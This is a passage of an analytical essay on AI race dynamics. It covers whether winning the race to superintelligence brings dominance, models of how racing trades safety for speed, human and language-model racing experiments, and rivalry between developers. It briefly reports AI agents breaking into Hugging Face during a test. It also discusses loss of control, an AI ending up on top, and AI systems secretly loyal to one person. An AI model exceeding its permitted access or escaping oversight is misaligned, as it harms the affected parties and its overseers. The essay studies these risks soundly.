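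Forty months is also far less than the 20 to 30 years that separated the armies in the Gulf. Research would have to run 60 times as fast as before to turn a four-month lead into a 20-year one.

Imitation would shrink the gap. Suppose the follower learns enough from the leader's publications and model outputs to move at four times the old pace before it automates anything. It then covers its remaining four months of work in one month, and the gap at that point is only ten months' work. Theft could also shrink the gap. If the follower steals a month-old model three months after the leader automated its research, it is again ten months' work behind. After that, it falls further behind only if it makes slower progress with the stolen model, for instance because it has fewer chips.

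Theft is a serious possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could bring a company to level four or five. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories, and he warned that a thief who took fewer precautions might reach superintelligence first. He proposes locking the laboratories down. AI might help with that, but nobody knows whether it will help defenders more than attackers.

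Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead has to be for dominance. People who expect dominance often seem to imagine a capability threshold at which an AI can overpower everyone with a weaker one. If progress is more continuous, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner's argument that large gaps are hard to open, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns at the frontier while followers can learn from the leader's models. An AI that kept finding more efficient training methods could escape those diminishing returns, unless its discoveries also became harder to make.

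### Factories, power and experiments

Slow deployment could shrink the advantage even if nobody steals or copies anything. Suppose a new weapon used to take 40 months, half for research and half for building, testing and training. Making research ten times as fast would cut the total to 22 months, so four months would bring about as much progress as seven did before. Even instant research would only double the speed, because building, testing and training would still take 20 months.

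In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon illustrates these delays with drone swarms. Even a brilliant design needs factories, and the armed forces have to reorganise around the new weapon, which takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the largest military gains may go to whoever uses AI to reform its defence industry. The Modern War Institute article draws on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to point out that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread. A state's ability to absorb them has often mattered more than its ability to invent them, so a country could win the race to superintelligence and gain less from it than the runner-up.

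Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If China stole or matched an American model, it might therefore build the resulting weapons faster than the United States.

The need for experiments also limits how quickly a superintelligent AI could make discoveries. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models how much intelligence speeds up discovery. When the remaining tasks are easy, trial and error also works quickly, and intelligence multiplies the speed by only 1.8. The multiplier is large when there are many possible answers and most are wrong. But then physical experiments have to rule out the wrong ones, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten a cell culture or a rocket test. This is a strong objection to the idea that the winner could build superweapons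 within weeks. It is a weaker objection when applied to hacking, because an AI can test its ideas on a computer.

Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down, but he expects robots to remove many of them by building more robots. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy would grow nearly fourteenfold in a decade, leaving any slower rival far behind. But rivals would also have that decade to copy or steal the technology. A leader only a few months ahead would have to rely mostly on software, especially cyberattacks.

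### Could a nuclear rival still resist?

Fearon thinks that even superintelligence would probably not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before 1945, an army had to defeat another army before it could threaten the population behind it. Nuclear weapons removed that condition, so a weak state can now deter a strong one. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

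To escape this situation, the winner would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder with cheap decoys, or by choosing its moves with a coin flip, which no intelligence would have the information to predict. Hackers might disable the systems that control the weapons, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also make hacking difficult by cutting those systems off from outside networks.

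Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and they might also be able to bring in small nuclear devices. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

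Most of these countermeasures take time, and Aschenbrenner's case depends on the leader moving too fast for them. A government that didn't realise how capable its rival's AI had become might start them too late. But AI would help both sides. The Modern War Institute article describes how AI could find submarines from tiny disturbances in water temperature, and could also send out underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature. According to the article, any decisive lead in this contest would probably be fleeting and hard to measure.

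A deeper objection is that Fearon's list of countermeasures is limited to what people can imagine. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think an artificial superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. On that view, guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power is like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders. But he thinks sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible if people may assume that an AI has any power the laws of physics allow. He adds that racing would then make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

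Fearon's argument is stronger against the claim that the winner would dominate completely than against the claim that it would gain a great deal. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them won the race and could overpower or outproduce every state without nuclear weapons, but had to leave the other eight nuclear powers alone, it would fall short of Bostrom's definition but still be far more powerful than any state in history. Fearon concedes that the first to use advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear power would not risk nuclear war to defend, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattacks could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while.

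### Who would hold the advantage?

A winner gains dominance only if it controls its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this undermines the case for a rapid victory. A fast intelligence explosion is the most likely way for a short lead to become decisive, but it also leaves less time to check each new system before that system builds the next one. Speed therefore raises both the chance of gaining a decisive capability and the chance of losing control. If control fails, no person or government has the advantage, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI itself could end up at the top of the international order. This objection depends on how hard alignment is. If a developer's methods for controlling AI worked at any speed, the developer could go through a fast explosion and end up with a decisive capability that it still controlled.

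A company would also be limited by its size and its lack of an army. Bostrom's critics in the reading group discussed a project with a billion-dollar budget, which would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Today's leading companies are far larger than that project, so they would need a much smaller multiple. But they still have no armies, and Christiano thought that a firm with economic dominance was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

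Even if the government took control, its citizens might not benefit. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a head of state or the leader of an AI project commands a workforce of AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Aschenbrenner fears the same concentration of power in a dictatorship, where obedient robot police would remove the threat of revolt.

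### Why belief in the prize is enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how the size of the prize affects the decision to race. Two sides each choose to race or hold back. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and their ranking matters more than their size.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
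| Race, after the corrections | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if a dominant strategy must be better in every case. A side that is certain its rival will hold back now gets 3 either way, but if there is any chance the rival will race, racing is still the better choice. Racing alone would have to be worth less than 3 for holding back to be the better response to a rival's restraint. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on their claim, which is not in the table, that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

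A government acts on the payoffs it believes it faces. Suppose, again for illustration, that racing alone is worth 4 if the prize is decisive and 2.5 if it isn't, because the racer has run the risks for little reward. A government that puts the chance of a decisive prize above one in three will expect more than 3 from racing alone, so it will race even if it thinks the prize probably isn't decisive.

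A mistaken belief about a rival can have the same effect. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the German programme never came close. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that what leaders believe about advanced AI matters more for stability than how fast it is approaching. Their beliefs may be hard to correct, because no test available today can show that a superintelligence nobody has built would not be decisive. The Modern War Institute article advises American officials to tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons to avoid worsening a nuclear competition with two major rivals.

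## How racing trades safety for speed

The first part of the argument's third premise is that rivals who expect the winner to dominate will trade safety for speed. Researchers have studied this claim mostly with mathematical models, and more recently with experiments in which people play a simple racing game for money.

### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions largely determine who wins when μ is small, but seldom do when μ is large, because the teams' capabilities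 then usually differ too much for skipping precautions to change the result.

In the model, a team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how bad a rival's safe success is for the team compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The model takes enmity as given, whatever its source.

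If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, they all face the same choice and pick the same safety level s, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of real AI researchers, who knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut gains it εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The cut therefore costs it ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost:

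se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Under this formula, extra teams add risk because a team with more rivals wins less often, and so less often suffers from its own carelessness, while a cut in safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose complete safety and there is no risk. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity were half as strong, the five teams would choose s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

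### Why knowledge can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1).

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the next matters, and the best team chooses

s = Δ/e.

Both values are again capped at 1. For e = 1 and μ = 2, these are the chances of disaster:

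| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose the race, so it risks little by skipping precautions. In a two-team race, a team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, while one with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, where 1 means taking every precaution. If both teams are weak, a careless one wins. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak can't choose to skip precautions only when it is.

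When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. At e = 1, the second team gets nothing if it loses, so it would drop all its precautions for a chance to win. The best team can stay ahead only if its safety is no greater than its advantage in capability. If the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, the better one chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of a full point, it could choose complete safety.

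Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. Today's developers are probably closer to the public case than to the others, because they sell their models and publish test scores, although they can hide what they haven't released.

Extra teams can also reduce the risk, but only if each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, and capability matters much more than precautions. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 1, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.

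### How much depends on the assumptions

Setting e = 1 is extreme, because it means that a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's safe success. Few governments would say that about a disaster that might kill everyone. With e = 0.1, five teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 3% if each team knows only its own, and 12% if all capabilities are public. So the model predicts that a race is very dangerous mainly between bitter enemies, but that a close race is risky even between rivals with little enmity if every team can see where the others stand.

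Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety always slows a team down. Miles Brundage doubts this, partly because customers may reward careful companies, and a model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives his doubts some support. In Tsoy's model, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. A firm that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

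But Tsoy finds that the company providing the model may invest too little in safety, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of that work. He also leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency can learn from complaints and refunds how much an unsafe chatbot costs it, but losing control of a superintelligence might happen only once, so a developer can't learn from experience how much harm it would do. Competition may therefore make AI products more reliable without making the race to superintelligence safer.

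In the basic model, the teams also make one choice and never revise it, but real developers can watch each other and respond. Armstrong and colleagues expect this to lead each team to cut its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same. Developers might also stop, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes that possibility in its model.

### Luck and the loser's mistakes

In the basic model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

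1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win. If the first state is half a point ahead, it wins 73% of the time when m = 2 and more than 99% of the time when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the result. Public knowledge of each state's capability can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how much luck matters. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Two states that know they are level will cut safety heavily if a tiny advantage decides the race. As luck matters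 more, the same cut gains them less, and they become careful faster than states that don't know each other's capability. With public knowledge, a state can also see that it is too far behind to bother racing.

Leaders' beliefs about an intelligence explosion affect how willing they are to cut corners. They have the most reason to do so if they think the first to automate AI research will certainly win, and less if they expect setbacks and expect rivals to copy the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may add risk needlessly.

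They illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and they spent heavily to build one quickly. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues had calculated that this was improbable before the Americans went ahead with the first test. The case is therefore better evidence of haste than of neglected safety.

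The missile race of the 1950s is also weak evidence that racing trades safety for speed. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. This false belief clearly sped up the race, but the number of missiles doesn't show which precautions anyone skipped.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that knows it is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the lagging state isn't very capable.

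Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits AI, since a system can do harm before anyone wins the race, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. When the loser's safety also counts, both states become less careful, because each controls only part of the danger and its own precautions protect it less. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses half the level of safety that the formula would otherwise give. The basic model may therefore overestimate how careful racing states would be.

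### When speed itself is the danger

A fast race could be dangerous even if no developer skipped any tests. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that researchers learn more about safety every month, so developers in a slower race reach each level of capability knowing more about safety. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

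In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so those two figures are not findings.

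The model's main contribution is to separate two causes of the extra speed. One is the contest for the prize. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a company that speeds up endangers its rivals' businesses as well as its own but ignores the harm to theirs. Under the common rule, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.0025. A racing company would require a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, impatience accounts for 0.0025, the externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075.

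The contest's share of the danger depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the chance under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, so the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%, or 44% if the racing companies face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

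These percentages are weak evidence about real companies, because Gan chose the strength of the contest that would make three companies race at the assumed speed. But in the model, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are too weak to make companies race that fast towards such a large danger. Real companies might do so because they think the risk is small. If they understood the risk, something like the contest would have to be driving them.

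Extra safety work reduces the danger less than one might expect. If every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies feel safer racing and raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before. If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

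The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four, if adding a company doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. But if the companies all published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge can add risk. Their finding is about knowing how good a rival is, which doesn't close the gap between companies the way sharing discoveries does.

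### The most optimistic team decides

All of these models assume that the teams know how dangerous their work is. In practice they have to guess, and some will guess too low. If any one of them can cause a disaster alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If each of n actors independently proceeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

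1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose five companies could each start a training run in which an AI redesigns itself, and that any such run would be disastrous. Each company assesses the risk honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the run is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten companies, it would be 65%.

All five companies could care only about humanity and still cause the disaster. The risk would be much lower if they agreed to start a run only when at least three of them judged it safe, because the chance that three or more would wrongly judge it safe is less than 1%. But a company that fears losing the race has a reason to reject such a rule, or to trust whichever test supports going ahead.

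The formula overstates the danger if the companies tend to make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same evaluation, either all of them are wrong or none is, and the chance stays at 10% however many companies there are. The curse also applies only to actions that turn out to be bad. If the training run were safe and useful, it would be good that one bold company could start it while the others hesitated.

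### What people do in a race

The models assume that teams act rationally. To test how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired the participants as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in every round: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

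The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

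When the maximum was high, two players could expect to earn less if both raced than if both played safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 60%, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each. Even so, people chose Unsafe in 56% of their first five rounds, averaged over all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict how they played. The regressions and the main text suggest that a 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, although one figure caption gives the opposite result. Simple strategic theory had predicted that almost everyone would choose Unsafe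 at 10% and 60%, and almost nobody would at 90%.

The most consistent result is that people copied their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This supports the idea of a ratchet, although the researchers caution that such associations don't prove that one round's choice caused the next.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers planned these analyses only after their main predictions had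 failed, so another team should repeat them before anyone relies on the results.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't test the premise that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. It also left out the shared danger of a race to superintelligence, in which the losers would also be exposed to the winner's mistakes. In the experiment, the winner's setback hurt nobody else, and the loser kept all the points from earlier rounds.

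The low stakes also bias the result, though it is hard to say in which direction. Someone who believes that a mistake could kill everyone may be far more careful than someone who could lose a few points. But people may also take risks for dominance over the world that they would never take for money, and no experimenter can offer such a prize. The participants also knew the exact odds and decided alone. In a real company, engineers can object, directors can overrule them and regulators can step in. Finding out whether any of this prevents cuts in safety requires looking at how real companies have behaved.

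### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote it, so it wasn't an independent check. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it reacted much less to its opponent's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, a much sharper response than people showed. Most of the models varied much less in how they played than the human players did.

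It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. In another test, its choices depended on which of two meaningless letters stood for Safe, although the rules were the same.

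The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither became steadily less safe as rivals were added, although most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest that they should. This is a weak test, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

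Instructions had a far larger effect than the number of rivals. Pham and colleagues told some models how willing their company's executive was to gamble, using six descriptions that ranged from cautious to bold. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference to how they played. If a developer let AI agents decide how fast to proceed, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than the danger itself.

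## How rivalry turns competitors into bad actors

The second part of the argument's third premise is that rivals in a race come to treat each other as enemies. A developer may cut its own testing without hostility toward anyone, but lying to rivals or stealing from them does a different kind of damage, because it makes any later agreement to slow down much harder to trust.

### What counts as a bad actor

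A bad actor deceives others, steals from them, sabotages their work or recklessly exposes them to danger, whatever its motives. A company that hides an alarming test result from a regulator is a bad actor even if its founders want to cure cancer. Hiring away a rival's best researchers by doubling their pay doesn't make a company a bad actor, even if the rival resents it. Recklessness is the hardest of these to judge. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether it was reckless depends on what it could have foreseen and which precautions it could have taken.

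People with decent aims can end up behaving badly by small steps. Suppose the head of a company believes her team is more careful than its nearest rival and concludes that the world will be safer if she wins. Skipping a test then looks like a way to protect the public from the rival, and so does hiding the skipped test from a regulator who might impose a delay. If the rival's head thinks the same about her, both can cheat while believing they are doing the right thing.

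The first of these steps has happened more than once. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AGI safely. Later, as Transformer recounts, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Both times, worry about how others were developing AI led people to start another competitor, though this doesn't make either company a bad actor.

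### The security dilemma

Even states that don't want to attack each other can become enemies, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, what one side does for its own safety makes the other side less safe. If a country buys tanks because it fears an invasion, its neighbour sees that the tanks could also be used to invade. The neighbour then buys tanks too, which seems to confirm the first country's fear.

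Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress causes little alarm because it can't advance into a neighbour's territory. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the same weapons serve both purposes. An AI system that finds flaws in software serves both purposes almost perfectly, since its user can either repair the flaws or exploit them. Whether advanced AI will make attack easier than defence is still unclear.

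American limits on chip exports show how the dilemma can work. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly, according to Transformer, because of a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. To Beijing, such a measure is hard to distinguish from an attempt to hold China down. In 2024 China set up a state fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry, which Americans could in turn take as evidence that China was racing. The example is imperfect because China had already set up two such funds before the restrictions.

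Official language can have the same effect. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that this wording made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it suggests that a slogan meant for American voters could weaken the people in China whom the US government most needs.

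*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states compete because no central authority protects them, not because they want to dominate. If so, each side could make the other safer by reassuring it. Jervis recognised that reassurance fails against a state that wants to expand, because such a state treats restraint as an opportunity. Much of the American debate about China is about whether it wants security or expansion.

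The security dilemma fits companies less well than it fits states. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but its rivals can't invade it, and it can sue anyone who steals from it.

### "Better dead than Red"

How much danger an actor will accept depends on its enmity towards its rival as well as its fear. Armstrong and colleagues' model represents this enmity as a number, e. The actor values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe success at 1 − e. If e is above 1, the actor would prefer a disaster to the rival's victory.

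Enmity below 1 can be dangerous too. Suppose an actor must either let a rival win safely or rush to win first, with a chance r of causing a disaster. Rushing is worth 1 − r to the actor, and letting the rival win is worth 1 − e, where e is the actor's enmity. The actor therefore rushes whenever r is less than e, so enmity is the largest risk of disaster it would run to stop the rival from winning.

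Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the communists was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Taken literally, the slogan corresponds to an enmity above 1. But an official with an enmity of only 0.1 would still tolerate a risk of just under 10%.

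Officials who think the rival is careless will accept even more risk. If they believe the rival has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, letting it win is worth only 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, at an enmity of 0.1. They would then run a risk of up to 37% to win first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives both reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks they could dominate democracies militarily.

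Cold War leaders did not fully act on the slogan. The United States didn't go to war to save Hungary from Soviet tanks in 1956, and both superpowers made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. But they still took large risks. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that during the crisis the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. That suggests their enmity was well below what the slogan implies, but still dangerously high.

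Many officials who favour racing probably don't think they are making this trade. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control of the AI is near zero can race without hostility toward rivals.

### What happens when people form groups

Hostility to groups they don't belong to could make people fear a rival's victory more than the rival's conduct justifies. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes to make people favour their own side. In experiments published in 1970 and 1971, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers then divided them into groups, supposedly by their guesses but in fact at random. Working alone, each boy split small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. Most boys gave more to boys in their own group.

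In a second experiment, 48 boys believed that the researchers had grouped them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Some choices made them weigh how much their own group earned against how far it came out ahead of the other. At one end of the scale, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other. At the other end he could give 7 and 1, which gave his own group 12 fewer points but put it 6 ahead. The boys leaned towards the larger lead, though many also leaned towards an equal split of 13 each, out of fairness.

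Later experiments narrowed the finding. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that the favouritism largely disappeared when participants' own earnings didn't depend on what others gave them. Many people may therefore favour their group because they expect favours in return. Amélie Mummendey and colleagues found much less favouritism when people handed out unpleasant noise instead of money, which suggests that people can favour their own group without being ready to hurt another.

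Other psychologists have compared groups with individuals in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side chooses to cooperate or compete. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) describes a version in which each side gets 60 if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one competes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each side gets 20 more by competing, whatever the other does, yet both get more if neither competes than if both do.

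*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons from games in which the two sides' interests partly conflict. Groups generally competed more than individuals. The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members decided jointly, and both conditions would hold in a race between governments. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally. This offers some hope that a government could restrain a rival by matching its behaviour.

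*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) tested whether groups compete more than individuals because their members want to please their own side. In the study, 236 female students each played the game once, either for themselves or as a member of a three-person group. Before choosing, each student spoke to her opponent for a minute over a video link. Some expected to discuss their decision afterwards with the students on their own side of the room, while others expected nobody to find out what they had chosen.

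Among students who expected that discussion, 50% of group members competed, compared with 14% of those playing for themselves. When the choice was secret, the figures were 26% and 17%, a difference that was not statistically significant. About half the group members in the secret condition still thought their teammates wanted them to compete, but most of them didn't.

We can't infer how a government would behave with its survival at stake from students who played a game once for about a pound. Diplomats deal with each other for years, and states have advisers whose job is to think ahead. But the effect of an audience probably applies to governments too, because a politician who negotiates with a rival has to answer to voters and a party. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing"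 with Chinese officials.

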